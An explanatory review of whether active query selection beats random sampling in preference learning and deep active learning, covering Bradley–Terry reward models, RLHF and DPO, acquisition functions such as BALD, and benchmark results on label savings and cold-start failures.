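# Whether active query selection beats random sampling in practice

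## What is being compared when active selection is tested against random sampling?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make between options. For example, a person watches two robot motions, or reads two answers to the same question, and says which is better. A model fitted to many such judgments can score options that nobody has compared. Judgments take people's time, so researchers have long tried to learn more from each one by carefully choosing which options to compare.

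A preference query is a request to say which of two options is better. Active selection picks the next queries by a rule that uses what the system has already learned, while random sampling draws them uniformly from the same pool of candidates. To compare the two methods, experimenters give both the same number of answers (the label budget) and see which produces the better model. The outcome depends a good deal on the selection rule and on how the experimenters state the gain.

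### From a comparison to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With language models, the two options are usually responses to the same prompt. In both settings, each answer provides little information. As Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, a choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down carries at most one bit.

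To turn choices into numbers, most of this work assumes that every option has a hidden reward *r* and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two options have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

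A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that gives each option a score r. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, or equivalently minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all labelled pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model already scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. A pair whose answer the model predicts correctly and confidently therefore barely changes the parameters, which is the simplest reason to think some queries are more useful than others.

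The scores then have to shape behaviour. A policy is the robot controller or language model whose behaviour the preferences are meant to train. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual route for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, sample pairs of responses from it, collect preferences and fit a reward model. They then train the policy π to maximise

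E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response, and π_ref the model from which training started. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from that starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the objective above satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

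−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. The language model thus doubles as its own reward model, and a selection rule can read an implicit reward straight off its probabilities.

Active selection changes only one step in this chain, the choice of which pairs to label. The later steps stay the same, and a gain at the labelling stage may or may not last through them.

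### Why choosing might help

Suppose a commuter's preferences depend only on the most she will pay to save ten minutes, a price between 0 and 1. If she never answers wrongly, her choice between a slow, free route and a fast one at price x shows whether her limit is above or below x. A system that chooses its queries can start at 0.5, move to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on her answer, and keep halving the remaining interval. After ten answers, that interval is 1/1,024 wide.

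Random prices do far worse. After n of them, the gap between the closest price she accepted and the closest she refused averages about 2/n, so a guess at its midpoint is off by at most about 1/n. Accuracy to one part in a thousand therefore takes on the order of a thousand answers. Most of those answers add nothing new. After a hundred random queries, about 98 of every 100 further ones will fall outside the gap, where earlier answers already settle the result. This example is standard in the theory of active learning. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) used it to show an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact count, with log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels replacing m random ones, so 11 replace 1,024.

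Even without noise, the exponential saving can disappear. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) shows this by moving the problem from a line to a circle, with a straight cut separating positive points from negative ones. If the cut slices off only a small share ε of the points, a learner has to find the slice before it can search for the edges. The slice could be in any of 1/ε places, so no rule for choosing queries improves much on random sampling. If the cut divides the circle more evenly, a few random queries find a point of each kind, and binary search then finds the two boundaries with the exponential saving. The learner does not know beforehand which case it faces.

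Dasgupta also analysed the natural generalisation of binary search, which always chooses the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. With N equally likely hypotheses, this greedy rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many labels as the best possible strategy. This guarantee is of little use when even the best strategy needs many labels. In one of his constructions, where a fixed number of positive points could be anywhere among m points, every strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) repeats, twenty years later, that exponential gains typically appear only for relatively simple classes of hypotheses and under favourable noise. Human preferences are noisy, and a reward model with millions of parameters is far more complex than a threshold on a line.

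### Rules for choosing

Outside the toy problem, the midpoint is unknown, so a learner selects queries with an acquisition function instead. This formula scores each candidate query, and the highest-scoring ones go to the annotator.

Predictive entropy is the most direct score. Let p be the learner's overall probability that the annotator will prefer A. The score is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. Selecting by this score sends the annotator the queries whose answers are hardest to predict. However, an answer can be hard to predict for two different reasons.

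For example, a learner might assign equal probability to two hypotheses, that a passenger likes fast driving or that she likes gentle driving. Query 1 shows her two drives that differ only in a detail she doesn't care about, so she picks each with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. Query 2 shows a fast drive and a gentle one. She picks the fast drive with probability 0.9 if she likes fast driving and 0.1 if she likes gentle driving, which also averages to 0.5 over the two hypotheses. Both queries have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, so a rule that selects queries by entropy ranks them equally.

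Her answer to Query 1 leaves the hypotheses at 50:50. Her answer to Query 2 moves them to 90:10. Information gain captures the difference by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true hypothesis θ:

information gain = H(average of p over θ) − average over θ of H(p given θ).

| | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if θ were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 (0.5 under both) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
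| Query 2 (0.9 or 0.1) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be removed with more labels. The 0.47 bits are aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the answers themselves and remains however many labels are collected. Asking Query 2 again after one answer would yield only 0.21 bits, and further repeats would yield less and less, approaching zero, while her occasional odd choice would stay just as unpredictable.

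Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, expressed information gain in a form they called BALD. It equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters, but a program can compute it from predicted answers alone, without refitting the model for every candidate query and every possible reply. They also warned that a pure entropy rule can keep choosing queries in regions where the answers are noisy. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested information gain, entropy and disagreement on simulated control tasks, using five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty. Only information gain matched or beat random sampling with all five.

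Ensemble disagreement estimates the same quantity with less computation. Several reward models, trained separately on the same answers, each predict p, and the score is the variance of their predictions. The score is zero for Query 1 and high for Query 2, provided that the models differ where data are lacking. Christiano and colleagues selected clips this way, called the method "a crude approximation", and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

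Volume removal comes from robotics, where a reward often consists of a few weights on known features such as speed or distance. Each answer makes some settings of the weights less plausible, and the rule picks the query expected to remove the most probability mass. In practice, it picks a query whose two answers are equally likely, so Query 1 and Query 2 again score the same. Two copies of the same motion would get a perfect score, even though comparing them is useless. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed using information gain instead, since it discounts queries that the person cannot answer reliably. In an illustration in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), volume removal presents a user with two nearly indistinguishable trajectories, while information gain produces a pair that is easy to judge.

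Optimal design, the older statistical approach, also treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. A D-optimal design chooses pairs to shrink the volume of the confidence region around the weights, while a G-optimal design chooses them to minimize the largest remaining prediction variance. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria depend only on the width of the confidence interval for a reward gap, not on its position. An interval from 0.5 to 2.5 is wide even though the winner is already known, whereas one from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow but leaves the winner in doubt. Their own design divides the width by the size of the gap, so more labels go to near-ties. The objection is persuasive when the aim is to predict the winner of each pair, but less so for RLHF, where the policy is trained on the size of the reward as well as its sign.

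Annotators usually receive queries in batches, and the top-scoring candidates tend to be near copies of one another, so answering one makes the rest redundant. Diversity rules are meant to prevent this. Bıyık and colleagues describe several, including one that groups a larger set of high scorers into clusters and sends the central query of each. Coverage rules ignore uncertainty and choose queries so that no candidate in the pool is far from a labelled one. Random sampling also spreads queries across the pool fairly well without a selection rule, which is one reason it is a stronger baseline than it sounds.

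Dueling-bandit rules were designed for a different problem, finding the best of several options through pairwise contests while showing as few poor ones as possible. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adapted three of them to language-model responses. InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability has the widest confidence interval. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions and takes the top response under each. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case showing against all others and pairs it with the rival against which it might do worst. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB often compare two strong answers, which helps find the best one but may not suit training.

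A rule labeled "uncertainty-based" may not select the most uncertain pairs, so its formula needs checking. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule with this label for online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses throughout training. The rule ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's own responses, then keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap means a confident prediction about which response is preferred, so the second step favors pairs with low predictive entropy. The rule's success or failure is therefore little evidence about selection by information gain.

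### The experiment and its result

Zhou and Biyik's study has the standard design. For each of 12 control tasks, they built a pool of 150,000 pairs of short motion segments. Each run started with 8 labelled pairs and added 60 more, one at a time, chosen either at random from the pool or by information gain. The labels came from a simulated annotator, a program that answers from a known reward function, and roughly 5 to 15% of its answers were wrong. After each label, they measured the probability that the updated reward model assigned to the answers to 3,000 held-out queries. They repeated this with 12 random seeds to produce two learning curves for each type of model, one for active selection and one for random sampling.

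A fair test should, among other things, compare active and random selection within the same type of model, so that only the selection rule changes. With an ensemble, active selection raised the normalised area under the curve by 0.12. With the paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty using an extended Kalman filter, it added 0.01, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.077). Yet the active filter beat the active ensemble by 0.05. Comparing the active filter with the randomly sampled ensemble would therefore show a gain of about 0.17, which a reader might credit to the choice of queries even though nearly all of it comes from the better model.

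Language-model experiments keep the same design but change what can be selected. Melikidze and colleagues label one pair for every prompt, so their rules decide only which two of the responses generated by 30 models are compared. Oh and colleagues also let the rule choose among prompts. Both arms have the same prompts, starting model and budget, but the responses come from the policy being trained, and the two policies differ after the first update. From then on, "the same pool" means that both arms generate candidates by the same procedure, though the candidates themselves differ.

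Given two curves, there are three common ways to state the result: the difference in final score, the difference in area under the curve, and the number of labels saved in reaching the same score. They can disagree in sign as well as in size. Take these invented accuracies:

| Labels | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 64% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Active selection | 52% | 66% | 73% | 74% |

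A paper could truthfully report any of four figures from these results. Active selection leads by 1 point at the end of the budget, but it trails by 3.5 points when averaged over the four checkpoints, a simple version of the area under the learning curve, because it started badly. It reaches 73% with 300 labels, a quarter fewer than the 400 that random sampling needs. To reach 70%, however, it needs about 57 more labels than random sampling.

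The label count is the measure most likely to look impressive, because learning curves flatten. Once a curve is nearly level, a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels. The commuter example is an extreme case. Ten chosen queries match a thousand random ones, yet if both methods receive a thousand labels, their estimates of her price differ by about a thousandth. Melikidze and colleagues report that their best rules match or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. That figure compares the amount of data used, so readers have to look up the difference in accuracy at equal label counts separately.

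All three statistics also depend on which score is plotted on the vertical axis. In the same study, one fixed recipe always pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model. It beat random pairing by 0.091 on the fine-tuned policy's average score across four benchmarks, but lost to random pairing by 0.178 on a benchmark for reward models.

None of the three includes computing time, and the amount that active selection adds varies widely. In the runs by Zhou and Biyik, active selection with the Kalman filter took 12.1 minutes, against 9.9 for random sampling. Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as much wall-clock time with active selection. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the cost of a label, which is high for a physician's judgment and close to nothing when another language model does the labelling.

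## Does active selection beat random sampling in ordinary supervised deep learning?

Researchers have tested active selection longest in classification, where a network learns to assign each image or text to one of several classes. A query asks an annotator for the class of one example, such as the digit in a scanned image. Experimenters can run large comparisons without new annotation because public datasets already contain the answers. They hide these answers and reveal only the ones that a rule selects. In these tests, active selection often beats random sampling by a small margin, and much of its early advantage disappeared once researchers trained the networks better.

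### Savings on handwritten digits

Selecting by uncertainty requires a way to measure the network's uncertainty. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. They left dropout on after training, passed each image through the network many times and treated the spread of the predictions as the model's uncertainty. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, starting with 20 labelled images and adding 10 at a time.

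The best rule tested chose the images whose most likely class had the lowest probability. It reached 5% error with 295 labels, while random sampling needed 835, and it reached 10% error with 120 labels, while random sampling needed 255. To reach 5% error, BALD, the information-gain rule, needed 335 labels, and a rule based on the standard deviation of the predictions needed 695, not much better than random.

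A saving of nearly two-thirds is large, but it comes from three repetitions on an easy dataset. Semi-supervised learning, which trains the network on unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, can also save labels. With 1,000 labels, the active learner had an error of 1.64%, while a semi-supervised network that Gal and colleagues cite had 1.53% without choosing which images to label. *Deep Bayesian Active Semi-Supervised Learning* (Rottmann, Kahl and Gottschalk, 2018) combined the two approaches and reported 2.06% error with 300 labels and 1.06% with 1,000. It used a different network, so its results are only loosely comparable with the earlier figures.

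The savings also depend on how many images a rule picks at once. In *BatchBALD* (2019), BALD's performance on MNIST dropped substantially as the batch grew from 1 image to 40, because BALD doesn't account for overlap between the images it picks. The paper's own method, which scores the batch jointly, consistently beat random sampling in one experiment where ordinary BALD did not.

### What better training leaves

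In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested whether such gains survive standard ways of improving a network, such as data augmentation, which means training on flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of each labelled image. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and increased the number of labels from 5,000 to 20,000 in steps of 2,500. Without augmentation, every active method beat random sampling, the best by 3.2 points. With augmentation, all the methods improved greatly and finished within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best method's lead of 1.4 points also shrank with augmentation, and some methods fell below random sampling.

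Semi-supervised training made a bigger difference. A network trained on 5,000 randomly chosen labels and the unlabelled pool almost matched what active methods achieved with 20,000 labels. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because active selection needs the same unlabelled pool. Adding active selection to semi-supervised training gained at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. The selection rule that produced this gain had difficulty matching random sampling on CIFAR-100, and random sampling did best with very small budgets.

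Active selection doesn't save more labels just because labels are expensive, though each label saved is worth more. Mittal and colleagues tested it on semantic segmentation, where labeling is expensive because an annotator has to outline every object in an image, which takes about 33 clicks per image. After five rounds of 5,000 clicks each, selecting by entropy led random sampling by 1.1 points on a standard measure of overlap with the true outlines. Semi-supervised training then raised the random baseline by 4.1 points, and no active method beat it.

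Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, tested whether the published gains could be reproduced. For each method, they drew five starting sets and trained five networks on each, for 25 runs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points, and no method differed significantly from random sampling. With that much variation, one lucky run can produce a gain as large as many published ones. But 25 runs can miss a real gain of half a point, so this result is stronger evidence against large advantages than against small ones.

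They also found that earlier papers had used weak baselines. Two papers reported accuracies for random sampling that differed by 13 points under the same settings, with 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled. In their own runs, random sampling reached 86.2% with 20% of the labels when they used stronger augmentation and averaged the network's weights over training. Without these techniques, it reached only 82.6%, even with twice as many labels.

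Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights, could reverse a result. Munjal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on 20% of CIFAR-10. Images selected by an active method gave 75.7% accuracy, against 74.1% for random ones. With a different optimiser, active selection gave 79.6% and random sampling 80.1%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with 25% of the labels and the improved training, two active methods beat random sampling by about 0.4 points in a single run.

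### Data chosen for one model and used by another

The experiments above mostly train the final model on data that the same kind of model selected. In practice, labelled data is often still used after the model that selected it has been replaced. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested the effect of changing models on four text classification datasets, using a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). Each model selected training data for itself and for the other two.

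At least one active rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and budget. But a team has to choose its rule before it has the labels that would show which rule works, and individual rules beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases. When a different model then trained on the selected data, that share fell to 37.5%, so randomly sampled data was usually better for training a different model.

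In the worst cases, active selection led to much lower accuracy than random sampling. The table gives a CNN's accuracy on customer reviews after labelling 20% of the pool. "Entropy" means choosing examples by one model's uncertainty, and "committee" means choosing them by disagreement among ten models trained on different samples of the data.

| Model that selected the data | Entropy | Committee |
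|---|---|---|
| None (random sampling) | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| CNN | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| SVM | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 65.2% |

Compared with random sampling, the CNN scored less than a point higher when trained on data selected using the CNN, but nearly nine points lower when trained on data selected by the LSTM committee. The LSTM also did worse on the committee's data, scoring 65.4% against 68.0% on random data. A bad selection can therefore hurt the model used to make it, and hurt a later model trained on the same data even more.

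Active selection did much better in named entity recognition, which marks the people, places and organisations in a text. Lowell and colleagues saw consistent gains, even when one model selected the data and another was trained on it. On the larger of their two datasets, with 20% of the data labelled, a simple tagging model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 77.6 with random sampling, 79.1 with its own selections and 78.7 with a neural network's selections. This may be because many sentences contain few or no names, so a random sample includes many sentences from which the model can learn little.

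### Questions that a model cannot learn

Selecting the examples a model is most uncertain about can also mean repeatedly selecting ones it learns nothing from. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They tried eight active methods with five models on four datasets. None reliably beat random sampling, and some did worse. They got the same result with starting sets from 5% to 50% of the pool, so a shortage of early labels could not explain it.

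To find the cause, they trained a model on the full dataset and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer to each question during training. For 25 to 30% of the questions in VQA-2, the main dataset, that probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions asked for a word printed on a car, which the models couldn't read, and others needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. In a second dataset, many were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Active methods selected a large share of such questions early, while random sampling selected them only in proportion to how common they were.

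Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool and repeated the experiment. Active selection needed a third to a half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the hardest-to-learn questions had been holding active selection back, but practitioners couldn't save labels this way, because identifying those questions required labels for the whole pool.

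BALD also failed here, although it is meant to ignore noise. Its score is based on the assumption that if a model is unsure because it lacks data, more data will help. A question about a printed word has a definite answer, so the uncertainty doesn't come from randomness in the answer. But a model that cannot read will stay unsure however many such labels it receives, because the uncertainty comes from the model's own limits. A better model could learn from the same questions.

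### Conditions in which gains recur

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, offer the best-supported defence of active selection. They argue that earlier studies contradict one another because each tried too narrow a range of datasets, starting budgets and batch sizes, often with badly tuned networks and no comparison with semi-supervised or self-supervised training. (Self-supervised training first teaches a network general features from unlabelled images.) Their own study addresses all of these gaps on five image datasets, with three sizes of starting set. They also chose the selection rules' settings on three datasets and applied them unchanged to the other two, as a practitioner would have to.

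Gains were generally larger where some classes were much rarer than others, as in photographs of skin lesions. Suppose one of ten classes makes up 1% of the pool. A thousand random labels will include about ten examples of that class, but it will determine a tenth of the score if all classes count equally. Selecting examples with uncertain predictions can find more of the rare class when the model's predictions for it are uncertain. Lüth and colleagues gave classes equal weight when scoring their naturally imbalanced datasets.

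The simulations in *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) show a similar effect on artificial data. Each example contained either a strong, common feature or a weak one that appeared in a fifth of the data. Models trained on examples selected for uncertainty or diversity learned the weak feature, while those trained on random samples learned little of it and had poor test accuracy. The data were designed to fit the theory, so the result shows how active selection can win but is weak evidence of how often it does.

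Munjal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about imbalance, since random sampling did best in the first two rounds on a skewed version of CIFAR-100. But the two experiments may have tested different things. Munjal and colleagues describe skewing the initial labelled set, and if the rest of the pool stayed balanced, random draws would have corrected the imbalance. The evidence from naturally skewed datasets is more relevant to practice, though even there some rules failed. On traffic-camera images, selection by entropy and by BALD each did worse than random sampling with one kind of training.

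BADGE was the most dependable rule and never did worse than random sampling in these tests. For each unlabelled image, it computes how the network's last layer would change if the network were trained on that image with its own best guess as the label. It then picks a varied set of images with large changes, so it selects for both uncertainty and diversity.

Good tuning also mattered. The tuned networks trained on 200 labels were about as accurate as an earlier study's networks trained on 1,000. This fivefold difference overstates how many labels tuning saved, because tuning used a labelled validation set five times the size of the starting set. With tuning, most selection rules also worked from smaller starting sets than previous studies had suggested. More labels make uncertainty estimates more reliable but don't guarantee a gain, and in the question-answering study even 200,000 starting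 labels were not enough.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In newer benchmarks, which start from stronger training, active selection still beats random sampling, but usually by a modest margin. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, tested three image datasets with budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 labels and repeated every experiment 20 times. With plain training, the best active method improved on random sampling by 1 to 4%, measured by the area under the accuracy curve. Augmentation and pretraining, combined with random sampling, improved on the same baseline by up to 60%. Some of that improvement came from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Someone had to pay for ImageNet's labels, but practitioners can now reuse the network at almost no cost.

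They then added active selection to the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each dataset. BADGE and margin sampling, which picks images whose two likeliest classes are nearly tied, still beat random sampling by a statistically significant amount. None of the good rules had a meaningful lead over the others. Core-set, a coverage rule, did not reliably beat random sampling. Better training therefore shrinks the advantage of active selection but doesn't always remove it, contrary to the harshest reading of the earlier audits. Active selection also takes more computing time. Werner and colleagues retrained the network after every 500 labels, so reaching 30,000 labels took 60 trainings, while random sampling needs only one.

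A classification test in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) was more favorable to active selection. Six established rules beat random sampling at all four checkpoints, finishing 0.9 to 2.7 points ahead. BADGE was again the best of the six. Halfway through the budget it had 60.5% accuracy, about what random sampling reached at the three-quarter mark, so it needed roughly a third fewer labels. The ranking of the rules still varies between studies, since Core-set came second here but was unreliable for Werner and colleagues.

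Details that papers rarely report may explain some of this. For *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues ran more than 4.5 million combinations of dataset (92 in all), rule, batch size and other settings, using small classifiers that train quickly. The results depended surprisingly heavily on the software implementation of a rule. In an earlier attempt to repeat a large benchmark, which they also describe, more than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random sampling.

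Choosing a query rule is still risky with pretraining. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), semi-supervised models beat fully supervised ones on three image datasets, but BALD did not reliably improve the semi-supervised models further. The paper's explanation is that BALD acquires irrelevant data because it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters in general, including those that hardly affect the task.

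In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of NLP researchers, respondents still cited doubts about effectiveness as a reason not to use active selection. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of its use in ecology, warns that selection rules can perform no better than random sampling, or worse, when labels are few, batches are large, or the data differ from those the model will be used on.

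### From class labels to comparisons

Several of these findings apply to preference queries. A poorly trained reward model, like a poorly trained classifier, can make a selection rule look better than it is. Pretraining should shrink the gains too, and Oh and colleagues cite language models' strong prior knowledge as one reason active selection added little in their experiments. Preference data also gets reused, and if one reward model chooses the pairs and a different model later trains on them, the text-classification results suggest that the early advantage over random sampling could become a disadvantage.

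Class imbalance has no direct counterpart in preference comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, and swapping the options reverses the answer, so random ordering keeps the two balanced. Some kinds of situation can still be rare, such as a near-collision in a robot's recorded motions or a medical question among everyday requests. Active selection might help with these for the same reason it helps with rare classes, but only if the reward model's measured uncertainty about them is high.

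The two settings differ more in their label noise. Most images of digits have one correct label, so labelling even a hard image once removes the uncertainty about it. This helps to explain why simple uncertainty rules do as well as information gain on such data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the noise depends on the pair and is greatest for near-ties, which an entropy rule prefers. Near-ties resemble the unlearnable questions in the visual study, except that repeated answers to a near-tie teach the model that the two rewards are close. Experiments that imitate annotator error by scrambling a fixed share of labels at random, as Munjal and colleagues did, do not reproduce noise that depends on the pair.

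The pool also has a different structure. A thousand images give a thousand possible queries, whereas a thousand robot motions give 499,500 possible pairs. Those pairs depend on only a thousand rewards, so many are redundant. For example, once the model knows that A beats B and B beats C, asking about A and C adds little. An active rule can skip such questions, but random sampling also benefits from the overlap, since each answer about one motion improves the model's predictions for the 998 other pairs that include it.

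## Why does uncertainty-based selection fail when few labels exist?

Cold start is the early phase of learning, when a model has too few labels for its uncertainty estimates to be useful. Rules that pick the most uncertain queries often do no better than random sampling in this phase, and sometimes do worse, even though this is when each label matters most and active selection should help most. For images, researchers have largely solved the problem by choosing typical examples first. For preference queries, most of the tested remedies instead give the model some prior knowledge. The one study that measured the effects of prior knowledge and query choice separately found that query choice added little.

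### How a bad start feeds itself

A few labels can't determine all the parameters of a reward model. The remaining parameters depend on something arbitrary, such as the network's random starting weights. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several small networks that share frozen language-model features. Before the first label arrives, that disagreement comes entirely from the starting weights.

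When few labels exist, the model's uncertainty estimates are arbitrary, but the selection rule still ranks queries by them. Its top choices tend to be odd items, or many similar items from one region where the model happens to be unsure. The next model trains on this skewed sample, and its uncertainty estimates determine the next batch.

For example, suppose a passenger's true reward for a drive is 1 × speed + 2 × smoothness, and she doesn't care which of two equivalent lanes the car uses. The drives differ in speed or smoothness in 90% of the pool's pairs and only in lane in the other 10%. The system draws three pairs at random, and all three differ in speed or smoothness, which has a 73% chance. She picks the drive that is one unit faster and one unit smoother in the first pair, and the one that is one unit smoother at the same speed in the second. In the third, she picks the drive that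 is one unit faster but one unit rougher, which she would do only 27% of the time.

If all weights start at zero, one training step of size 2 on the Bradley–Terry loss simply adds up the differences between the chosen and rejected drives. The estimated weights are 2 for speed, 1 for smoothness and 0 for lane, so the model has the trade-off the wrong way round. Here is how an entropy rule scores two possible next queries:

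| Next query | Model's probability for the first option | Entropy | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster but rougher, or slower but smoother | 73% | 0.84 bits | 27% |
| The same drive in either lane | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

Her answer to the speed question would probably contradict the model, but the selection rule ranks the lane question higher and fills a batch of ten with copies of it. Her answers to the lane question are equally likely to go either way. About a third of the time, the ten answers split 7–3 or more unevenly, and a 7–3 split gives lane a weight of 0.85. Lane questions then have an entropy of 0.88 bits, still higher than the speed question's, so the rule selects more of them. The model's trade-off between speed and smoothness stays wrong. A random batch of ten would have contained about nine useful pairs.

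A learner that selects queries by information gain would stop asking about lanes sooner, because each coin-flip answer narrows the range of plausible lane weights and lowers the score of the next lane question. But the learner has to start with a realistic range of weights.

### Hard examples make poor first lessons

Better uncertainty estimates do not necessarily help when there are few labels. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its uncertainty to choose images for a new network. The new network started with 10 labels and received 10 more per round. Averaged over 100 networks, choosing the images the fully trained network was most uncertain about did even worse than ordinary uncertainty rules. The paper suggests that ordinary rules do less damage because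 their poor estimates make them behave more like random sampling.

However, the fully trained network's uncertainty indicates which images are hard in general, not which ones would most improve a network trained on few labels. The experiment is therefore evidence against starting with hard images, but it doesn't rule out selecting images by correctly computed information gain.

The paper also offers a theory of why hard items should wait. It divides the data into an easy region, which holds a share p of the examples, and a hard region, where each label counts for only a fraction α of a label in the easy one. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

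p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(α m₂),

where E is a learning curve that falls as labels accumulate. In the paper's example, p = 0.8, α = 0.1 and E(m) = e^(−m). One more label then reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 · e^(−m₁) in the easy region and 0.02 · e^(−0.1 m₂) in the hard one. At the start, the easy label is worth 40 times as much. If labels arrive in proportion to the size of the regions, the two are equally valuable at a total of about 4.7 labels, and at 10 the hard label is worth about 60 times as much. (The curve sets this scale, so the numbers don't correspond to real budgets.)

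The proposed reversal is that typical items suit small budgets and uncertain items suit large ones. Hacohen and colleagues prove this for learning curves that fall exponentially and for a pair of linear classifiers under certain conditions, but rely on experiments for deep networks. The theory also assumes that the error eventually reaches zero everywhere. Questions that a model can't learn, like those Karamcheti and colleagues found in visual question answering, violate this assumption and aren't worth choosing at any budget.

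### Typical examples and coverage

TypiClust, the method that Hacohen and colleagues built on this theory, needs no labels to choose its first batch. It works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images, so that similar images receive similar features.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next batch. At least one batch's worth of clusters then contains no labelled image.
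3. From the largest of these unlabelled clusters, pick the most typical image, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

With ten labels on CIFAR-10, a semi-supervised network reached 93.2% accuracy when TypiClust chose the images, 39.4 points more than when they were chosen at random. Part of this gain comes from covering every class. Ten random images cover only about 6.5 of the ten classes on average, and a network can't predict a class it has no labels for, so accuracy with random sampling can average at most about 65%. But TypiClust also clearly beat random images drawn equally from every class, so typicality itself must help. Clustering and typicality both proved necessary, since performance fell when a random or atypical image was chosen from each cluster, or when typical images were chosen without clustering.

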